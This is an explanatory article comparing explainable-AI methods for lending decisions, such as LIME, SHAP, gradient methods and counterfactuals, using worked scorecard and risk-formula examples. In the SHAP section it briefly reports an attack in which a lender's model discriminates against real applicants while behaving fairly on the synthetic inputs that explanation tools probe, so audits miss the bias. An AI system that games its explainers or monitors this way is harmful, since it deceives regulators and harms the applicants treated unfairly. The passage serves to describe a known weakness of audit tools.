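# Comparing Explainable AI Methods for High-Stakes Decisions

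## Automated decisions and the explanations people are given

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that looks for ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular result. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which the software derives its own rule from past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Such a rule can be accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow. This is a serious problem in lending, medicine, hiring and fraud control, where a wrong result can harm someone. Researchers have built many methods for explaining these results, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, but different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision.

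A woman asks her bank for a loan, and the bank refuses. A model scored her application before anyone at the bank looked at it. A model is a rule that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. Here the prediction is a number of points that rises as the predicted risk of default falls. The bank has set a decision threshold, the score at which a prediction leads to an action. It lends only to people with 540 points or more, and she has 510. The figures are invented, but lenders have long used scorecards of this general form.

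| Feature | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score, the same for everyone | | 500 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +70 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 1 | −15 |
| Existing debt | €3,000 | −5 |
| Time at current address | 4 months | −40 |
| Total | | 510 |

The bank sets the threshold as a matter of policy, separately from the model. If it lowered the threshold to 510, she would get her loan without any change to the model or her finances. Some firms set two thresholds and have people review the scores in between. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a fraud model at a large online retailer that scores payments from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores meaning higher risk. The retailer automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of transactions)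 and automatically rejects those that score 617 or more (3.2%). Human analysts review the rest.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 54% of the financial firms in its survey use AI for credit risk and underwriting, which means deciding whom to lend to and on what terms. That figure includes firms still running pilots, and it counts firms, so it doesn't show how many applicants have their applications decided by a machine. In some markets, nearly all of them may. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs Kenya's association of digital lenders, wrote in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that the country's 256 licensed digital lenders have paid out 8.37 million loans, and that models made the decisions without a credit officer reading the applications. Mutiso speaks for the industry and cites no study,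 though the number of loans makes his claim plausible.

### Four parties and their questions

Not every automated system needs to explain its decisions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of machines that sort mail by postal code. People can do without explanations when errors do little harm, or when long use has shown that a system works. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a bank may want its model to treat applicants fairly but be unable to write a complete set of tests for fairness, and an explanation at least gives people something to inspect.

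What they want to inspect depends on who they are. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal is right and what she can do about it. If the bank's records are wrong and she has lived at her address for six years, she needs to know that the address counted in the decision. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) add in *Explaining Explainability* that an explanation can help someone in her position judge whether to take legal action, for instance over suspected discrimination, or work out how to improve her score. In many places the law entitles her to some account of the decision.

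The loan officer who sees the applicant's score, by contrast, has to decide whether to follow it or overrule it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduced a software toolkit from IBM Research, offers the officer examples of past customers who resemble the applicant, along with how well they repaid. The officer can act on this information, but the applicant mostly can't. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) describes almost the same case, in which the reason given for a refusal is that Person A's credit score was similar to Person B's. It concludes that such an explanation might help an engineer but has little or no value for the person who wanted the loan.

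The lender's risk staff, including the people who build and check its models, care less about any single applicant than about whether the model behaves sensibly across all the loans it will score, and whether it relies on an accidental pattern that will fail later. Bauer and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its developers could have seen many correct answers in a row without suspecting a problem.

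Regulators also examine the whole model, but they look for signs of unlawful treatment. The Bank for International Settlements has started Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to prototype explanation tools for financial supervisors, who could use them to check that a bank treats similar customers consistently. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of regulators called explainability important or critical to their objectives, but only half of the financial firms used any explanation method. Of the AI vendors who answered, 52% rated their financial clients' skill with such methods as low or non-existent.

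Researchers use the terms local and global for part of this difference in needs. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a follow-up paper on the IBM toolkit, assigns a global explanation to the data scientist and a justification of the individual result to the bank customer.

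The scorecard shows that an explanation of the whole model can be a poor explanation of one decision, and the reverse. The applicant lost 40 points for the time she had lived at her current address, more than for any other feature. Most of the bank's customers have lived in one place for years and lose nothing on that feature, so it would hardly register in an average over all customers. A risk manager could correctly learn from that average what drives the model in general, but it would be useless to the applicant. If recent immigrants nearly always have a short time at their address, the rule penalizes them as a group, but a regulator could not learn that from the explanation of her decision alone.

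Even an explanation that addresses the right question can fail because of its form. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that technical detail alone does not give applicants knowledge they can act on. It cites experiments in which people who received the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods were unsure how to interpret it.

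### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The scorecard is a glass-box model, which means it is simple enough for people to see exactly how it calculates a result. The table above explains the applicant's result by showing the entire calculation. Bauer and colleagues give linear and logistic regression as the standard examples of glass-box models, since they store what they have learned as one coefficient, or weight, per feature.

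Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that combines several hundred features, so that the effect of a short time at one address depends on income, the age of the bank account and many other things. Nobody can write out that calculation as a short table. The bank can still run a separate method on the trained model to produce a similar table, perhaps with the same five rows, which is called a post hoc explanation. It may summarize the model well or poorly, and the reader can't tell which from the table alone.

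In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation which approximates a model loses information, so for some inputs it must differ from what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has concluded that people should prefer models they can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg are more wary, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody still has to check. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning. The warning has less force for a five-line scorecard, which is hard to misread in this way, than for large models whose makers advertise them as transparent.

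### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg mainly object that researchers often conflate these properties, even though an explanation can easily have one without the other.

Instead of sending applicants the table, the bank in the scorecard example could use a text generator trained on letters in which loan officers explained past refusals. The applicant's letter gives two reasons, her existing debt and her missed payment. Both facts are true, and an experienced officer might have written the same thing. But she lost only 20 points for the two together, and she was 30 short. If she pays off the debt and applies again next month, she will score 515 and the bank will refuse her again. If she had lived at her address long enough to lose no points for it, she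 would have scored 550 and received the loan, even with the debt and the missed payment.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility dominates in this kind of generator and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Lenders could realistically use such a set-up. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the payments-industry outlet PYMNTS, reports that banks now let AI tools draft loan memos as well as score business borrowers, often without updating their own rules.

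An applicant would have complained about a letter that made no sense, but a convincing letter that misstates the model's reasons leads them to fix the wrong thing. It could also reassure a regulator who reads a sample of such letters and finds only debts and missed payments. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

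Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers have to use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Because any method will fail on some input, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of cases, rather than whether it is faithful at all. The applicant's letter gives their proposal some support. It was partly accurate, since the debt and the missed payment did lower her score, but it left out the feature that lowered it most.

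### Three levels of testing

Anyone comparing two explanation methods has to decide what to measure, and on whom. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels, and researchers still use their scheme.

The cheapest level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no human participants. A computer scores each explanation by a formal measure, such as how few features it contains, so the test can cover thousands of decisions. But someone has to choose the measure, and a short explanation is not always a good one. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests fit best where experiments with people have already shown that the type of model or explanation is useful, where a method is too immature to test with people, or where testing it with people would be ethically doubtful.

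Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people but gives them a simplified task. Volunteers might see two explanations of a loan refusal and pick the better one. They might instead use an explanation and the applicant's details to predict the model's output, which is known as forward simulation, or name a change to those details that would have got her the loan. Lay volunteers are easier to find and cheaper than loan officers, so the groups can be larger. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that almost nobody has to predict a model's output in a real job, and they doubt that being able to do so is either necessary or sufficient for making good decisions with the model's help.

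An application-grounded test has real users do their real task. For example, loan officers would decide on actual applications, and the researchers would count bad loans and wrongful refusals. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend an extra comparison with explanations written by human experts, to see how much a good explanation could help. Amarasinghe and colleagues insist that one group of officers also see the model's score without any explanation, because otherwise an improvement might come entirely from the score. They also ask for real data, success measures that match the organisation's goals, and enough cases to support the statistics. Few such studies exist because professionals' time is expensive and access to live systems is hard to get. Cheaper tests would be a fair substitute if their results predicted what happens with real users, but Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which measures do that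 for which applications.

Testing an explanation with real users on a real task does not establish whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Such a tool might satisfy a bank that only wanted its officers to make fewer mistakes, but it would not help an applicant find out what to change or a regulator check what the model had used against that applicant.

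## How the compared methods produce an explanation

To tell whether an explanation describes a model's reasoning, people need to know how the method computed it. For the 510-point scorecard, most methods would give the same figures as long as they shared a baseline, meaning the values that stand in for a feature when a method treats it as absent. The scorecard adds up the points for each feature separately, so a short time at one address costs 40 points whatever the applicant earns. Methods start to disagree when the effect of one feature depends on another, as in this invented model of the risk that a borrower will default:

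risk = 0.05 + 0.10M + 0.20U + 0.15MU

M is 1 for applicants who have missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. U is 1 for applicants with high card use, who owe close to the limit on their credit cards. The last term adds 0.15 only for applicants with both problems. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.30.

| Missed payment (M) | High card use (U) | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Approve |
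| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Refuse |

The bank refuses an applicant with a missed payment and high card use. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, an explanation has to account for the difference between 0.50 and 0.05, which is 0.45. Of this, 0.10 clearly comes from the missed payment and 0.20 from the card use. The other 0.15 arises only because the applicant has both problems, and the methods differ mainly in how they treat it.

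### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method is ablation. It resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how much the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's data and φᵢ is the figure for feature i. Without the missed payment, the man's risk would be 0.25, so M gets 0.25. Without the high card use, it would be 0.15, so U gets 0.35. These figures add up to 0.60, more than the 0.45 to be explained, because ablation counts the joint effect of the two features twice, once when each feature is removed.

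Ablation can also miss a cause. Suppose a different model gave a risk of 0.50 to anyone with at least one of the two problems. Removing either one would leave the man's risk at 0.50, so ablation would give both features a score of zero even though nothing else raised his risk. This often happens with correlated features, since one can supply the information lost when the other is removed.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used an early form of the method, covering parts of a picture to see how an image classifier's output changed. The user has to choose the baseline and decide what counts as one feature. For example, a bank would get different results from removing twelve monthly payment records one by one than from removing them all together.

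### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, varies many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text. The software makes random copies of the case with some components switched off and runs the model on each copy. It gives each copy a weight of

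exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

The credit example has only four possible copies, so LIME could use all of them. If it weights them equally, the best linear formula is 0.0125 + 0.175M + 0.275U. A missed payment raises the risk by 0.10 for people with low card use and by 0.25 for people with high card use. The coefficient of M, 0.175, is the average of the two. But the formula gives the man's risk as 0.4625 instead of 0.50. A linear formula has no term for the joint effect, so it is off by 0.0375 at all four points.

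If D² is the number of features on which a copy differs from the applicant, the coefficient for M works out as 0.10 + 0.15 / (1 + q), where q = exp(−1/σ²). The coefficient for U is always 0.10 higher. As the kernel narrows, both approach the ablation figures:

| Kernel width σ | M | U |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.310 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.347 |
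| Close to 0 | 0.250 | 0.350 |

None of these rows is wrong. A wide kernel describes the model's behavior across many kinds of applicants, and a narrow one its behavior for people very like this man. But someone who sees only "missed payment: 0.21" can't tell which of these the number describes.

Real models have too many combinations of features to try them all. HELOC, a home-loan dataset in the *OpenXAI* benchmark (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), has 23 features, and switching each one on or off would give about 8.4 million copies. LIME therefore takes a random sample. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

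Because the samples are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, review several attempts to fix this. GLIME draws its samples directly from a region close to the case, US-LIME concentrates on samples near the decision boundary, and BayLIME starts from prior expectations about the coefficients. Their own method, EAGLE, picks the samples that should most reduce uncertainty about the coefficients, and reports how uncertain each coefficient remains. In their experiments, which included a German credit dataset, EAGLE's explanations were more reproducible than those of GLIME, US-LIME and others. Better sampling can't determine how wide the neighborhood should be, though, so even perfectly stable runs with σ = 1 and σ = 2 would still give different figures.

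Users also choose the number of samples, the distance measure and the maximum number of features to report. With a maximum of one, this applicant's explanation would include only his card use. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the formula's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

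### Shapley values, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Another way to explain the 0.45 is to start from the baseline and add the applicant's features one by one. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.15, and the card use then raises it to 0.50, so M gets 0.10 and U gets 0.35. If the card use is added first, U gets 0.20 and M gets 0.25. The two amounts add up to 0.45 in either order, but the feature added last gets the whole joint effect.

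The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, is the average over all orders. M gets (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175 and U gets (0.35 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.275, so they share the joint effect equally. For d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

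Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea and several existing methods together under the name SHAP. They proved that among explanations that add up one figure per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the figures sum to the output being explained, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's figure never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an arbitrary split. However, it takes v as given and doesn't specify how to compute an output for an applicant whose card use is "absent".

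Exact calculation needs an output for each of the 2ᵈ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, consider that generally infeasible above 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets around this by fitting a linear formula to a sample of copies, as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the d features has the weight

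(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant. In the credit example this fixes the risks of 0.05 and 0.50. The two remaining copies have equal weights and suggest effects of 0.10 and 0.20, which leaves 0.15 unassigned, and least squares splits that evenly.

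LIME with equal weights also gave 0.175 and 0.275, but it matches the Shapley values only because the joint effect involves just two features. If three features had to occur together, equal-weight LIME would give each a quarter of the joint effect, while the Shapley value would give each a third. Lundberg and Lee point out more generally that LIME's usual weights don't recover Shapley values.

TreeSHAP computes the values without sampling for models built from decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a way to track all sets of features in a single pass down each tree. The running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. They explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree model with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

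Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether people find an equal split natural. They showed 34 online workers a small tree for disease risk, in which a patient with both fever and cough had a risk 60 points above the average, and asked them to divide the 60 points. An even split was the most common answer. That makes the Shapley rule plausible to people, but it doesn't show whether the figures are faithful to a model.

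The same paper offers SHAP interaction values, which avoid the split by reporting joint effects separately. In the credit example, they are 0.10 for the missed payment, 0.20 for the card use and 0.15 for the combination. A single figure per feature does not show the effect of the combination, which took this applicant over the threshold.

### Absent features when features are correlated

SHAP users often replace the single baseline with a background set of real customers. Suppose the bank has 1,000 of them: 600 with neither problem, 200 with only high card use, 80 with only a missed payment, and 120 with both, so the two problems tend to occur together. Their average risk is 0.152, so the explanation now has to account for 0.348.

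To calculate the Shapley values, the software needs the expected risk of a customer given only that he missed a payment, so it has to fill in his card use. The interventional approach draws card use from all customers, 32% of whom have high use, and gives an expected risk of 0.262. The conditional approach draws only from customers who also missed a payment, 60% of whom have high use, and gives 0.36.

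| How the method fills in an absent feature | M | U |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline, M = 0 and U = 0 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Interventional | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Conditional | 0.182 | 0.166 |
| Training counts in a tree that splits on M first | 0.204 | 0.144 |
| Training counts in a tree that splits on U first | 0.133 | 0.215 |

The last four rows use the same model, applicant and customers, but the more important feature differs between them. A lender that reported only the top reason would cite high card use under the interventional approach and the missed payment under the conditional one.

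Researchers disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional approach. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing and colleagues favor the interventional approach because the conditional one confuses correlation with what a feature does in the model, and can even credit a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. Aas and colleagues reply that the interventional approach runs the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a high income with almost no tax paid, where its outputs may mean little. For an applicant who wants to know which features counted against him, Janzing and colleagues' argument seems stronger. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but KernelSHAP normally assumes that the features are independent, which makes it interventional in practice.

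Running the model on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible to manipulate the explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP. A lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial copies these methods generate, and the explanations would not reveal the discrimination.

TreeSHAP's original version has a different weakness. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. The weights don't account for what the features lower in the tree imply about the absent one. As the table's last two rows show, two trees can predict the same risk as each other for every applicant but produce different explanations, only because they split on the features in a different order. TreeSHAP can also run interventionally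 on a background dataset, and Sarpong and Commey recommend this version as the default for tabular data.

### Gradient methods

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The structure of neural networks makes gradients quick to compute. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used them to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classification, with one backward pass through the network. They reasoned that any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so the gradients can serve as the weights of a linear model.

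In the credit example, the gradient for M is 0.10 + 0.15U and the gradient for U is 0.20 + 0.15M. At the applicant's values they are 0.25 and 0.35, the same as the ablation figures. The figures match only because this model's risk changes at a constant rate when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. The calculation also treats a missed payment as a quantity that could shrink by 1%, which makes more sense for a debt or an income.

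Gradients understate a feature's importance when its effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. In a lending model, the first few missed payments might raise the risk steeply and later ones hardly at all. An applicant with ten missed payments would then get a gradient near zero for missed payments, even though they were the main reason he was refused.

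Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature contributed to the total. The applicant's values are both 1, so his figures stay at 0.25 and 0.35. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature with the value 0 can never get any credit. If a system encodes black as 0, this method will never highlight a black ball on a white background. The way a bank codes its data can cause the same problem. If the bank stored "no missed payments" as 1 and "missed a payment" as 0, the model's predictions could stay exactly the same, but the applicant's missed payment would get zero credit.

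Integrated gradients deals with both problems by looking at the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

where b is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In the example, M and U both equal α along this path. The gradient for M is therefore 0.10 + 0.15α, which rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and averages 0.175. The average for U is 0.275. The figures always sum to the difference between the two outputs, here 0.45.

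Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. With one step, taken at the applicant's own values, the example gives 0.25 and 0.35 again. With 20 steps, it gives 0.179 and 0.279, which sum to about 0.458, close to 0.45. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing these totals and adding steps if they differ too much.

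Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and carries no information, such as a black image. A loan application has no obvious equivalent. If the bank used as its baseline a customer who had also missed a payment but had low card use, M would get 0 and U would get 0.35. These scores correctly explain why this man's risk is higher than that customer's, but they are misleading as an explanation of why the bank refused him.

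Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here, but it can differ from them even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path between them. The Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain basic requirements, but others later found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since proved that it is the only such method under four other sets of requirements. As with SHAP, the proofs justify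 the calculation once someone has chosen a baseline.

SmoothGrad tackles the problem that gradients in a large network can jump around between inputs that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noise)

The user sets the amount of noise and the number of copies. In tests on images, noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. These results were judged by eye because there was no ground truth. In the credit example, the random changes cancel out, so the averages stay at 0.25 and 0.35.

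However, the noise can push inputs outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle left in SmoothGrad's images to this, and proposes a variant that adapts the sampling. The applicant's M and U are both at their maximum of 1, so about three quarters of his noisy copies would have at least one of them above 1. With noise of 0.15, discarding those copies would lower his figures to about 0.232 and 0.332.

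All four gradient methods change features without accounting for correlations between them. Integrated gradients, for example, computes gradients for imaginary applicants with half a missed payment. The methods also need a model with usable gradients. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A lender that uses tree ensembles therefore has to choose another method.

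### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation looks for a change that would have led to approval, rather than dividing up the 0.45. In the example, removing the missed payment lowers the risk to 0.25 and removing the high card use lowers it to 0.15, both below the threshold of 0.30. Either change alone is therefore a counterfactual, even though every method so far has ranked card use above the missed payment when measured from a clean record.

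Wachter and colleagues introduced such explanations to the field in 2017. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give their search as a problem of finding the altered data x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first part penalizes results that miss this target and the second penalizes large changes. The search raises the tuning parameter λ to make sure that the result reaches the target.

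The user has to choose the distance measure, and this choice can determine which counterfactual the applicant sees. If all changes count equally, the two options tie. If the bank recorded card use on a scale from 0 to 1 and the formula stayed the same, lowering card use from 1 to 0.42 would be enough, and the search would return that change instead of erasing the missed payment.

It would also be better advice, since he can pay down his cards but can't undo a missed payment. Researchers use the term recourse for a feasible way to get a better decision later. The original search can't rule out impossible changes. According to the comparison by State and colleagues, the later method DiCE accepts constraints that rule them out and can return a varied set of options. Their own tool, REASONX, lets users state constraints as linear conditions and leave some values open, so an applicant could ask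 which levels of card use would lead to approval given his payment record. REASONX works on decision trees. For any other model, it needs a tree that imitates the original, and the accuracy of its answers depends on how closely the tree matches that model.

Constraints can also help with correlated features. Without them, a search may suggest doubling an applicant's income while his tax payments stay the same.

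Unlike the other explanations of the applicant's risk, counterfactuals depend on the threshold. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.20, all the figures for M and U would stay the same. But removing the missed payment would no longer get him the loan, because his risk would still be 0.25.

### Glass-box additive models

A glass-box additive model has the form

f(x) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

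A generalized additive model has a separate function for each feature, which people can draw as a curve, and may include a few joint terms for pairs of features. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version, learns these functions from many small decision trees. The explanation of a prediction is the list of terms the model added up.

The formula in the credit example is already such a model. If the bank scored people with it, the explanation would read 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50, with the joint effect listed separately. LIME's formula, 0.0125 + 0.175M + 0.275U, approximates the bank's model, but it would be an exact explanation if the bank used it to score applicants. How much accuracy a lender would lose by using a simpler model is an empirical question.

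Even here, someone has to choose a reference point. Many additive models center their terms, so that each shows a difference from the average. If all four types of applicant were equally common, the same model's prediction would break down into an average risk of 0.2375, plus 0.0875 for the missed payment, 0.1375 for the card use and 0.0375 for having both. The total is still 0.50, but the joint effect looks much smaller.

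The developer also decides which pairs of features may have joint terms and how smooth the curves should be. If two features are so correlated that they carry nearly the same information, training may put most of the weight on either one, and a retrained model may switch to the other. Applicants with identical records could then get different reasons from one year to the next, even though each explanation would correctly describe its own model.

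### Different questions about one refusal

The methods give different results for this applicant because they measure different things, and none of the results is wrong. The figures below use the clean-record baseline for any method that needs a baseline.

| Method | M and U | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.25, 0.35 | How far would the risk fall without this feature alone? | Outputs | One model run per feature, plus one |
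| LIME | From 0.175, 0.275 to 0.25, 0.35 | Which linear formula fits the model best near this applicant? | Outputs | One run per sample, often thousands |
| KernelSHAP | 0.175, 0.275 | What does the feature add on average, over all orders? | Outputs | One run per sample and background case |
| TreeSHAP | 0.175, 0.275 | The same, for tree models | The trees | A fraction of a second |
| Gradient | 0.25, 0.35 | How fast does the risk change with this feature at the applicant's values? | Gradients | One backward pass |
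| Gradient times input | 0.25, 0.35 | What would the feature contribute if the model were linear? | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175, 0.275 | How much does the feature add as all features move together from the baseline? | Gradients | 20 to 300 passes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25, 0.35 | What is the average gradient among slightly altered copies? | Gradients | About 50 passes |
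| Counterfactual search | Change either one | What would have led to approval? | Outputs, for the original method | Depends on the search |
| Glass-box model | 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 jointly | Which terms did the model add up? | The whole model | Almost nothing after training |

An applicant who wants the loan next year needs the counterfactual. A developer who suspects the model relies too much on card use would learn more from the joint effect, which most of the methods don't show. A bank that bought its model from a vendor and sees only the scores can't use the gradient methods or TreeSHAP.

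Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. They would also check that both methods had enough samples and were explaining the same output before calling the disagreement real. The last check matters in lending because a bank can explain either the risk or the decision. If the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the man's Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, because the refusal needed both problems. Ablation gives 1 and 1, and the gradients are both zero, since no tiny change in his record would have changed the decision.

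## How the quality of an explanation is scored

For the applicant with a missed payment and high card use, ablation gave figures of 0.25 and 0.35, and the Shapley value gave 0.175 and 0.275. To find out which pair describes the model better, researchers usually compute a score with a formula that grades an explanation without asking people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed a new score or a variant of an old one, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness, and researchers have not agreed on which to use. Few scores come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

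### Deletion and insertion

A deletion score tests whether an explanation ranks the features correctly. The software resets the top-ranked feature to its baseline value, then the next one as well, and so on, and adds up the model's outputs along the way:

deletion = f(x without the top 1) + f(x without the top 2) + … + f(x without all d)

Deletion replaces features with their baseline values in order of rank and adds up the model's outputs across the steps. If the top-ranked features drive the output, it falls early, so a good ranking gives a low sum. Insertion starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them in order of rank, so a good ranking gives a high sum.

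In the credit model, risk = 0.05 + 0.10M + 0.20U + 0.15MU, where M is the missed payment and U is the card use. The applicant has M = 1 and U = 1, so the risk is 0.50. Removing a feature sets it to the baseline of zero. Removing card use first lowers the risk by 0.35, to 0.15, while removing the missed payment first lowers it by 0.25, to 0.25. Removing both leaves a risk of 0.05. The deletion score is the sum of the risks left after each removal, and lower is better. An explanation that ranks card use first scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for one that ranks the missed payment first.

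Now suppose the lender uses population averages as the baseline. If 60% of its customers have high card use and 10% have missed a payment, removing the card use means setting U to 0.6, and removing the missed payment means setting M to 0.1.

| Baseline | Fall in risk without M | Fall in risk without U | Deletion score, M first | Deletion score, U first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0, U = 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
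| M = 0.1, U = 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.14 | 0.464 | 0.549 |

The explanation that ranks the missed payment first now scores better, and insertion scores reverse in the same way. High card use is so common among these customers that replacing it with the average barely lowers the risk, while a missed payment is rare, so replacing it lowers the risk more. Using the value from a randomly chosen customer instead would lower the risk by the same amounts on average, so the reversal isn't caused by the averages being fractional. Both baselines are reasonable, since using zero compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, and using the averages compares him with a typical customer. But a vendor that could choose the baseline after seeing the results could make either explanation score better.

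### How far the baseline decides the winner

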